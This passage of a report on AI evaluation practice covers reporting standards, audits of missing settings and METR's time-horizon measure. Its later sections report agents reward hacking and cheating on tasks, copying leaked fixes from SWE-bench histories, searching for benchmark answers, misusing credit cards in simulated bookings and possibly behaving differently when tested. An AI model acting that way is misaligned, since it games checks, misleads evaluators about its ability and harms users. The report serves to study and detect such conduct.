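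The date of the run helps to identify the model behind an alias and shows how old a result is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimated how far the models in academic papers trailed the best model available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but the test date had to be estimated for most of them. In the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that give dates may differ in other ways too, so the estimated dates may not explain the difference. This uncertainty would not arise if all the papers gave their test dates.

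The record of a score needs to include the benchmark's version and a list of the items the evaluator ran. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to one part of MATH-500, a shorter version of the test. Evaluators have good reason to use part of a benchmark, since running all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench with an agent costs thousands of dollars per model. Disputes arise when they don't say so and readers compare a partial result with a full one. Even a shared recipe for choosing items can select different ones when it is rerun. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran a product-matching test from Stanford's HELM with the official recipe and got different items because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A list of item identifiers would have prevented this.

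Prompts should be published word for word. Biderman and colleagues measured Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, at 56.7% on the science test ARC-Challenge when the prompt left out the answer options and at 81.3% when it listed them under letters. They infer from the pattern of published scores that the developers of Mixtral and Llama used the lettered version, but they couldn't find this documented in the technical reports. People who tried to replicate the scores with the other prompt got much lower numbers and couldn't see why. The sampling settings should be published with the prompt. "We used greedy decoding" (a temperature of 0) leaves out the limit on output length, so a reader can't tell a wrong answer from one that the harness cut short.

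An agent test also needs the scaffold's version, the list of tools and the stopping rule. The execution environment usually comes as a container image, a package with the operating system and all the software a task needs. Many evaluators identify the image by a tag such as "latest", but its maintainer can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest is safer because it is calculated from the image's contents, so any change to the image changes the digest. If a rerun fails and the image was identified only by a tag, there may be no way to tell whether the agent got worse or the environment changed.

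A published score also needs the scorer's version and a definition of the metric. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the model's total loss on the text and $N$ is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 by token and 8.79 by word from the same Llama-2-7B loss on the same text. Lower perplexity is better, so a reader who compares the two numbers will conclude that one program damaged the model.

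The number of runs and how the evaluator combined them show whether a score is an average or the best of many attempts. The budget covers tokens, tool calls, time and money. If the evaluator doesn't report it, two methods can look equally good even when one uses a thousand times as much as the other. On CocoaBench, an agent benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

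A released score should come with a record of exclusions and failures, because evaluators treat them differently. Epoch AI's provider test, which counted persistent server errors as wrong answers, shows how much that choice can affect a score. A useful breakdown counts refusals, time-outs, broken tool calls and wrong results separately. With the analysis code, readers can also resolve disagreements about how averages and error bars were calculated.

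### A completed record

This example describes a test of a fictional model, Heron 2, on a fictional benchmark, RepairBench, in which an agent fixes bugs in Python programs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | heron-2-2026-08-14 (not the alias "heron-2-latest") |
| Access route | Developer's own API, interface version 2 |
| Date of run | 3–5 September 2026 |
| Items | RepairBench 1.3, 300 items; identifiers attached |
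| Exclusions | 6 items, removed before the run because the reference fix fails in the container; identifiers attached |
| Prompts | System message and task template attached word for word; no solved examples |
| Sampling settings | Reasoning effort "high"; up to 64,000 output tokens per reply; temperature and seed not adjustable on this interface |
| Scaffold and tools | PlainAgent 2.1, commit 4e7a…; command line and file editor; stops after 100 steps or 60 minutes |
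| Container image | Digest sha256:9f2c…; no network access |
| Scorer | RepairBench test runner, commit b81d…; correct only if all tests pass |
| Runs | 4 attempts per item, 1,176 in total; the score is the mean |
| Result | 720 of 1,176 correct (61.2%); standard error 2.5 points, from the 294 item averages |
| Failures | 310 failed the tests, 84 hit a limit, 31 broke on malformed tool calls, 19 were refusals, 12 were container crashes after one retry (counted as wrong) |
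| Budget | 1.76 billion input and 23.5 million output tokens; about $1,880 at list prices |
| Analysis code | Script at commit 07dd…, with a table of marks by item and attempt |

A reader can already work out that counting the six excluded items as failures would lower the score only to 60.0%, so the exclusions can't explain a ten-point gap with someone else's result. The reader can also work out that each correct fix cost about $2.60, including the cost of failed attempts.

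### How evaluation software produces the record

The evaluation software handles most of these facts during the run, so it can save them without extra work for the evaluator. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the lm-eval library, say that naming an lm-eval task and version has become a de facto reporting standard. One configuration file contains the task's prompt, settings and scoring rule, so an evaluator who changes any of them can share that file too. The software computes standard errors by default and has an option to save every output and mark to disk.

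The defaults in lm-eval are also choices. Its maintainers follow the procedure that language model developers agree on, if there is one, and otherwise turn to the benchmark's official code, so a default score may differ from what the benchmark's creators would have measured. People can also exploit a fixed default. Biderman and colleagues report that people tuned models to the separators that particular versions of lm-eval placed in the prompt, which raised the models' scores on a public leaderboard without improving the underlying skill.

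Stanford publishes the prompts and outputs behind HELM's scores, so outsiders can compare their own reruns with the official results item by item. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, writes a log file for every evaluation, containing the settings and each item's messages and scores.

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the open Olmo models, released the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard (OLMES). It fixes choices that used to vary from paper to paper, such as the format of the prompt and whether the model sees the answer options. In June 2026 Ai2 added software, described in *olmo-eval* (2026), that keeps the definition of a benchmark separate from the way a model runs on it, so an evaluator can add tools or switch containers without changing the scoring. Short names identify benchmark variants. For example, "arc_challenge:mc:3shot" is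 ARC-Challenge in multiple-choice form with three solved examples. The software stores each run's configuration and results in a uniform format. It reports a standard error and the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect, and it compares two versions of a model question by question. Ai2 built it for people who test a model repeatedly during development. It should produce good records, but the developer still decides whether to share them.

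OpenAI released evaluation code alongside its scores in a small library called simple-evals. Biderman and colleagues cite it as proof that a developer can separate its evaluation code from its internal software, though with considerable effort. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in the code repository that it would stop updating the library for new models and results. It kept the repository to host the reference code for three of its own benchmarks, HealthBench, BrowseComp and SimpleQA.

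### A shared format for results

HELM, lm-eval and Inspect save their records in incompatible formats, and many scores exist only in papers and blog posts. Every Eval Ever is a common format for all these results, with a public database on Hugging Face. By May 2026 the database contained over 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 source formats.

Each run gets one file with four blocks of information, and a fifth block is optional:

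- The source block covers who produced the result and whether that was the model's developer or a third party. It also distinguishes a score copied from a paper or leaderboard from one that came directly out of a run.
- The model block contains the model's name and the API provider or inference engine.
- The configuration block holds settings such as temperature and the output limit. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing, so that nobody mistakes a blank for a default value.
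- The results block gives the scores, their uncertainty and the meaning of the metric, including whether higher is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language and poor on a coding test.
- The optional block is a separate file with the prompt, output and mark for each item. For agents it can include every tool call.

Converters translate the logs of the three harnesses automatically, and a validator checks each file before it enters the database. Accepted records are permanent, so a contributor who finds an error adds a correction or retraction. If two results conflict, as LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores do, the database keeps both, and the records show that they came from different harnesses.

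The format accepts incomplete records, which is its main strength and its main weakness. A strict format would exclude most existing results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the stored results at up to $370,000, excluding agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, so existing results are worth saving. But a file can pass validation and still lack most of the information needed for a rerun. Batzner and colleagues also concede that the format can reveal a discrepancy but not its cause, for example when nobody recorded how the provider served the model.

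### Cards for readers

Other formats are meant for people who want to judge a score without opening a data file. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for each model. The card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, and the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each capability. It has separate sections for safety results and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues want the cards to be easy to write, and they completed three as examples. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, they listed 11 capability scores but could give a metric for only five.

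Evaluation Cards is a website that builds its pages automatically from Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions and model catalogues, so evaluators don't need to do anything. Reuel and colleagues derived its framework from a review of 52 papers and refined the site through interviews with 12 practitioners and policy specialists. Each page shows whether a result includes the settings needed to rerun it, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of the score agree, without assigning grades. The default view gives warnings about missing information in plain language, and researchers can also see the missing fields by name.

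The two formats set very different thresholds. An EvalCard has no dedicated field for temperature, output limit or date, although its author can add them in a footnote. A developer could therefore complete an EvalCard and still fail Evaluation Cards' minimal test of whether the evaluation can be rerun.

Bordes and colleagues proposed Eval Factsheets in 2025 to document the evaluation method, much as older datasheets document a dataset. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues object that a factsheet written after the evaluation doesn't standardise the process and can make questionable practices look respectable. The same objection applies to an EvalCard or any other form that the evaluator fills in once the results are known. Tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities have their own reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

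### What the audits found

Evaluation Cards reports the largest audit of missing fields. Its minimal test requires only the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens for an ordinary benchmark. For an agent benchmark, it also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one required field. The maximum number of output tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the evaluation plan and the run limits.

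Across 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores reported by both the developer and a third party, third parties had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and developers 0.0%.

Reuel and colleagues' data come from harness logs, leaderboards and contributed files, so a blank field means the setting didn't reach the database. The evaluator may still have published it in the appendix of a paper. The 96.5% is therefore a fair estimate of how often the settings are not recorded alongside the score, but it overstates how often a determined reader would fail to find them. The comparison of developers with third parties uses less than 0.4% of the pairs in the database. The difference between the two groups may also partly reflect their tools, because a third party that uses a public harness gets a log that converts automatically, while a developer's score often comes from an announcement.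 Even so, five in six fields were blank for the third parties.

The same audit found that the median completeness of benchmark documentation was 10.7%, measured against 28 fields, but this result is weaker. Many of those fields come from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other 424, a low figure may reflect the missing description more than gaps in the benchmark's own documentation.

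Batzner and colleagues report that 23% of rows in Every Eval Ever give the temperature. This figure is an average across the 31 source formats, each weighted equally, so a format with a few hundred rows counts as much as one with tens of thousands. The serving platform appears in 27% of rows by this method but in only 2% of all rows counted together. IBM Research's article presents the 2% for platforms and "less than 25%" for temperature as comparable. It also attributes both figures to model providers, although much of the data comes from leaderboards and other third parties.

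Gringras and Salahshoor examined the papers themselves, which avoids missing settings that were reported in a paper but not copied into a database. From 112,303 search results, they selected 18,574 records of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers with full text available, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Most of the papers are by users of AI rather than benchmark specialists, so the figures don't describe leaderboards or developers' reports. To improve reporting, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for journals to enforce.

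Moghadasi and Ghaderi did a much smaller audit, covering the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks, along with their code repositories. One auditor scored each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Field | 8 agent benchmarks | 4 static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, items and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
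| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by digest, and none reported the cost of running the models. The agent papers average lower than the other papers because of the fields that both groups share, above all cost and the description of the benchmark. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field pulls the agent papers' average down, but in their own data the agent papers score higher on that field than they do overall, and without it their average would fall to 0.36.

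The audit is a rough measurement, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge, because one auditor scored only twelve papers. The scoring also isn't entirely consistent. SWE-bench lost half a point because its paper doesn't name the inference engine for an open model, while AgentBench got full marks on that item despite the same omission. Treating them alike would raise SWE-bench from 0.20 to 0.30 or lower AgentBench from 0.70 to 0.60. The audit also doesn't cover the many later papers that report scores on these benchmarks. Its most solid finding, that none of the twelve papers gives cost figures or image digests, hardly depends on the auditor's judgement.

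### The case against heavy reporting duties

Critics of long reporting requirements can point to the work involved. Evaluation code often depends on a company's internal software, and the history of simple-evals suggests that even a rich developer may lose interest in maintaining a public version. Small teams have fewer people to spare for documentation. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and a report published after the launch will miss most of its readers.

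Confidentiality is another objection, because a scaffold or system prompt may be part of what a company sells. Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that researchers leave out the budget because it makes their results look expensive.

Forms may also fail in practice. According to Reuel and colleagues, manual forms duplicate effort that already goes into model documentation, and evaluators have historically not adopted them widely. Requiring forms would add work without adding information if people wrote "not applicable" in half the boxes.

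The best solution is to generate the record automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source agent tools. These save a structured record at the end of every run. Each record then takes almost no effort to produce, and it also helps the team that made it when they have to reconstruct an earlier configuration. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers, and they conclude that better software would help more than stricter peer review.

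This answers the objection about labour where versions, settings, token counts and dates are concerned, but not for facts that the software has no access to, such as the reason for an exclusion or a change that a provider made on its servers. Automatic checks are also shallow. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validator would accept a temperature of 999.

To keep the system prompt confidential, their record format stores a fingerprint of it. Readers can tell whether two runs used the same prompt, but not what the prompt was. This settles some disputes, though it doesn't let readers rerun the evaluation.

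Labour alone can't explain the missing fields. A developer has to set an output limit to run a test and could publish it in a few words, so when an announcement leaves it out, the more likely reason is that nobody requires it. The owner of a leaderboard could require it without waiting for industry-wide agreement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a record with each score and show beside the score which fields are blank.

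### What official guidance requires

In the United States, NIST published voluntary draft guidelines on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results, and NIST invited comments on all of it. NIST plans further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, since automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) follows a similar order and makes protocol design and elicitation experiments the first steps in running a test. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government blog post, recommends sharing enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

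The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force for the companies that sign it. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the EU's AI Office, say its central demand is for state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question. Article 55 of the AI Act itself requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for models with systemic risk. The code's reproducibility requirement gives developers a reason to keep a full record of their methods. But it doesn't oblige them to publish that record, and they can satisfy a regulator with evidence that the public never sees.

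### Registering the plan in advance

Even a perfect method record can mislead, because it describes only the run that the evaluator chose to report. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best score. If chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of two points, the reported score will be about three points above the true level on average.

Preregistration addresses selective reporting by having evaluators file their plan before they see the results. Medicine requires it for most clinical trials because drug companies had incentives to bury unfavourable findings. Carro and colleagues, who argue that AI developers have similar incentives, examined recent reports on the largest developers' models and found little information on why the developers chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had run others.

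Under the PREP-Eval protocol, evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, which they register before running anything. They can still change course, but they must document and justify each deviation. This flexibility matters for capability tests because good elicitation depends on trying things out and adapting to the model. One way to combine experimentation with registration is to explore freely on practice items, then register the chosen setup before running it once on the real ones.

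Gringras and Salahshoor registered their hypotheses and analysis for *Frontier Lag* beforehand, and the paper reports that one hypothesis, about whether positive and negative findings differ, did not hold up. Without a registered plan, they could have dropped that hypothesis without readers knowing.

Benchmark evaluators seem to have hardly begun preregistering their plans. Evaluation Cards includes a field for a link to a preregistration, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks, though this is partly because the field is new and few people know it exists. The funding proposal *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* argues that outsiders need a way to check a registration, which is also what its author wants to build. An evaluator could publish a time-stamped fingerprint of the plan and reveal the plan itself with the results, so that competitors learn nothing early and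 nobody can alter it unnoticed. An evaluator could still register ten different plans and reveal only the one that worked, so the registry would also have to show how many plans each evaluator had filed.

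## Releasing transcripts, raw data and analysis code

An outsider who has the score for every attempt and the analysis code can recompute a published result, leave out doubtful items or try a different statistical model. If the transcripts are available, they can also judge whether each attempt was scored correctly.

METR's time horizon is a good test of what such releases achieve. It is one of the most cited measurements of AI progress, and METR releases its data and code but keeps most of its tasks private.

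### How METR gets from marks to hours

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

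The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from three collections: SWAA, whose tasks take people seconds; HCAST, whose tasks take from about a minute to many hours; and RE-Bench, which has five long machine-learning research problems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the time for tasks that have no usable human time.

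Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits this curve to the marks:

$$P(\text{success}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of $t$ lowers the input to the logistic function by $b$.

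Take a model with $h = 120$ minutes and $b = 0.6$. The curve predicts 65% success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, we need the input at which the logistic function equals 0.8, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4 / b} = 120 \times 2^{-2.31} \approx 24 \text{ minutes}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found across models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. METR's formulas use natural logarithms, which changes the slope (0.87 instead of 0.6 here) but not the horizons.

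The result depends heavily on the slope $b$. The same two-hour model would have an 80% horizon of 41 minutes if $b$ were 0.9 and 11 minutes if it were 0.4.

### What METR releases and what it keeps

METR has published code for reproducing its figures since the original paper. Its public files now also cover both versions of the task suite.

| Part of the measurement | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
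| Analysis | Code that fits the curves and the trend | |
| Results | Marks and details of the runs | Transcripts of attempts at private tasks |
| Human times | One figure per task, labelled as measured or estimated | The individual times behind each average |
| Tasks | Topics of the HCAST tasks; full statements and solutions for 34 tasks | Full statements and solutions for the other 194 |

The 34 public tasks consist of one of the 66 in SWAA, 28 of the 157 in HCAST and all five in RE-Bench. METR asks developers not to train on them.

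METR also grades tasks by privacy in its data. "Fully private" is the strictest grade, "public problem" means the problem itself has appeared in public, and "easy to memorise" marks tasks whose answers a model could recall. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* uses these grades to recalculate the trend with fully private tasks only. The original suite of 170 tasks had only 32 fully private tasks outside SWAA.

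One of the paper's authors replied that this threw away nearly all the statistical power. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by a factor of $\sqrt{170/32} \approx 2.3$. Leaving out SWAA also removes the models from before 2023, which can do few of the other tasks, and cuts the trend from about six years to two. The shorter span triples the error on the trend's slope, and the two effects together multiply that error by 6.9. The grades made it possible to ask whether public tasks had distorted the trend, but there were too few private tasks to answer the question.

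The records also show how METR's estimates changed when it revised its task suite in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scorers had errors or tasks were easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

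Data releases can lag behind published results. By December 2025, METR had published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but readers who wanted to fit other curves to the data were still asking it to update the results file. METR brought the data up to date in its January release.

### What outsiders found

That December discussion began with a forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, which used METR's task metadata to count the tasks behind the year's headline results. During 2025, the best models' horizons rose through the range from one to four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

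The post also argued that a developer could raise its models' horizon by training on similar problems, since HCAST's paper describes every task and many in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. It offered no evidence that any developer had done so deliberately. A developer could do so unintentionally, because companies already train these skills for commercial reasons.

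The post's third argument, that the exponential trend might be almost built into the logistic curve, held up less well. Commenters tested it below the post without having to run a model. A METR employee tried a deliberately crude alternative curve, which still produced an exponential trend. Another commenter had estimated success separately around each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. A third copied METR's repository and removed the SWAA tasks from a plot of average success against task length. The slope hardly changed (−0.076 per doubling of length instead of −0.072), although the share of variance explained fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The post's author then moved towards the view that the choice of curve didn't matter for the trend.

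The 80% horizon has proved less reliable. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, calls it "kind of an afterthought". METR doesn't estimate it separately but reads it off a two-parameter curve, so results on very long tasks can change the figure for short ones. A model that improves on tasks it rarely solves may flatten its curve and so lower its 80% horizon. According to the note, a more flexible curve would be better, but METR has too few tasks to fit one. A 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

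*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another forum post, argued that the published 80% horizons were about ten times too long. It refitted the data with a model from educational testing that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In the refit, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. "80% success on one-hour tasks" could therefore mean 80% on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or 80% on one picked at random. The second standard is stricter, because at that level the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

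For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's statistical model gave an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes under the first definition and about five minutes under the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its method was closer to the second definition, since the curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length, including hard ones. The post's author then withdrew the claim that METR used the first. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought the post's results differed from his probably because it treated errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Together, these results suggest that the data don't determine the 80% horizon even to within a factor of several.

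The same post fitted four growth curves to the horizons over time. The curves fit past data about equally well, but their forecasts diverge. The 50% horizon reaches one working month in September 2028 on average if growth is steadily exponential, and in November 2027 if growth accelerates. For a horizon of 125 years, a threshold some forecasters use, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Any single date forecast from METR's data therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of growth.

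Other re-analyses change the measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each model with METR's human testers and estimates the task length up to which the model is more reliable than they are. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months over the same period. But the comparison needs a good estimate of how often people fail, and METR says in its note that its testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) refits the data with alternative curves and publishes code that repeats the whole analysis with one command, so readers can check this re-analysis as they can METR's.

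### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error that had affected all its fits. Alexander Barry explained it later that month in a note for METR on how modelling choices affect the results. The software should have looked for the curve that made the observed marks most probable. It actually maximised

$$10 \times (\text{weighted log-likelihood}) - \beta^2$$

where $\beta$ is the slope in natural-log form. The second term is a regularisation penalty. Statisticians add such terms to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one favoured shallow curves for no good reason.

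A shallow curve causes the largest errors for the strongest models, because the suite has few tasks that they fail. Suppose we know only that a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at 9.9 hours with a slope of $b = 0.6$, and at 11.5 hours with a slope of 0.55. METR's correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on most earlier ones. It generally raised the 80% horizons.

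The evidence doesn't show whether METR's staff or an outsider found the mistake behind this correction. Barry's note, METR's update log and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) all mention the correction without saying who found the mistake or how. METR's Beth Barnes and David Rein discussed it in an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, but the lesson they took from it was to look at the data on a graph. Openness does let anyone check the correction by running the fit with and without the penalty.

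Barry went on to look for other weaknesses, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. The effects of some reasonable changes were larger than that of the mistake:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard method, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
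| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

Most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5 to 10% when Barry removed the public tasks. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every attempt at one of those tasks, which its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. Barry concludes that a few tasks can strongly influence the estimate, which seems a more likely explanation here than contamination.

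The adjustment for task lengths is rougher. METR has measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry calculates that 20% of METR's estimated times are too long or too short by more than a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to be overestimates, and they have the most influence on a strong model's horizon. He can't remove the errors, so he adds more in simulation, observes how the horizon changes and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without errors. He warns against relying on the exact results.

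He also showed that the standard logistic curve can give a model a lower 50% horizon when its results improve. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so each failure there counts heavily against a steep fit. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the likelihood as much as ten failures where it predicts 50%. Removing those few failures allowed a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

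Most of these variations stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. The variations matter little for the long-run trend, since horizons have grown from seconds to hours. But they are a good reason not to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20%.

### What only transcripts reveal

None of these re-analyses could show whether the marks were correct. If an agent copied an answer and the scorer passed it, the results file records an ordinary success. For example, an outsider with only the first set of marks could not have detected, by fitting a different curve, the reward hacking described above that led METR to halve its estimate for GPT-5.4.

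METR searches for such cases after every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review each flagged run before METR decides its score. Staff also hold "pizza parties" to read transcripts together. According to the interview, they find that some successes involved cheating and some failures were the evaluator's fault, for example because the environment blocked internet access that the task needed or a file never reached the container. These invalid failures are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary limits of the model.

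Reviewers who find cheating have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the four cheating attempts are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes.

Counting attempts in which the agent cheated as failures may understate its ability, because it might have succeeded without cheating. Dropping those attempts assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do, although it does show what the agent can get past a scorer.

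METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a far larger difference than any of Barry's alternative analyses made. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, so two of the three can't be used as estimates of ability. Publishing only one figure would have hidden how often the model cheated, which was the most important finding.

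If a results file kept the original mark, the reviewers' verdict and the final mark in separate columns, readers could apply their own rule for scoring cheating. Without the transcripts, they would still have to trust the reviewers on what counts as cheating.

### Reading logs at scale

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a project that also published its transcripts. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, with more than one scaffold on many of the benchmarks, to separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and the test. A shared harness spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines and cut the time needed from weeks to hours. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each.

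Scores alone were enough for some findings. For example, a higher reasoning-effort setting didn't improve accuracy in most comparisons, though this was measured on 2025 models and may not hold for current ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also searched the logs with the help of a language model. They found that some agents looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which can turn a failure into a false success. Some misused credit cards in simulated flight bookings, a serious fault in a booking agent that an accuracy figure may not show at all. The search also turned up a human error. A scaffold for the customer-service test tau-bench contained solved examples taken from the test itself, so it would have looked good on accuracy figures alone.

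HAL released all its logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls and would take over 100,000 hours to read at an ordinary speed. In practice, readers have to search them, either for something they already know to look for or by using a model to flag anything odd. Models miss some cheating and flag some innocent runs, so a person should read at least a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged runs before anyone publishes a rate of cheating.

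People can find some faults by reading transcripts and then look for them everywhere, as with the leak in SWE-bench Verified. In September 2025 a researcher at Meta reported on the benchmark's public issue page that the environments contained parts of each project's later history, sometimes including the fix for the bug. Agents built on several companies' models had looked there during their attempts. The maintainers then began removing the later history. The benchmark had been in use for about a year by then, and the problem did not show in its test results because a copied fix passes the tests as well as an original one.

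Transcripts let researchers estimate how much such a leak affected an old score. Suppose an agent solved 350 of the 500 items, and a search of its transcripts shows that it consulted the later history in 20 of those successes. Without that help, its score would have been between 66%, if it had failed all 20, and 70%, if it had still solved them all. Without transcripts, researchers would have to rerun the agent in a repaired environment, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. The old environments could still inflate scores after the leak was discovered, as in the IQuest-Coder case above.

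### What publishing transcripts costs

A transcript normally opens with the task and, if the agent succeeds, contains a solution, so publishing it exposes the task. When METR tests an open-weight model through an outside provider, it requires one that retains no data from the private tasks, to prevent accidental exposure. Publishing full transcripts of those runs would undo that precaution.

Transcripts are also better training material than the items alone, because a developer can learn what to practise from an item but can see each step of the solution in a successful transcript. Developers might train on transcripts deliberately, or their web crawlers might collect them, and either would cause contamination. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about task descriptions, which reveal far less.

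Some transcripts also contain private or dangerous information that shouldn't be public. An agent that browses the web may copy names, addresses or private messages into its log. Logs can also record passwords and access keys that the evaluator left in the environment. In a cybersecurity test, the transcript of a successful attempt is a worked example of an attack. Publishing it may be harmless if the target was a textbook exercise, but not if the same weakness exists in software that people use.

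Even a complete release may lack the most informative part, the model's reasoning, because several developers withhold it and send evaluators a summary or nothing. Reviewers can then see from the log that an agent opened a file containing the answer, but not whether it was looking for the answer or found it by chance. They can still disqualify the result, since the agent saw the answer either way. They will find it harder to tell whether the model meant to cheat, or to notice when an agent recognised a test and changed its behaviour.

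### Encryption, redaction and access on request

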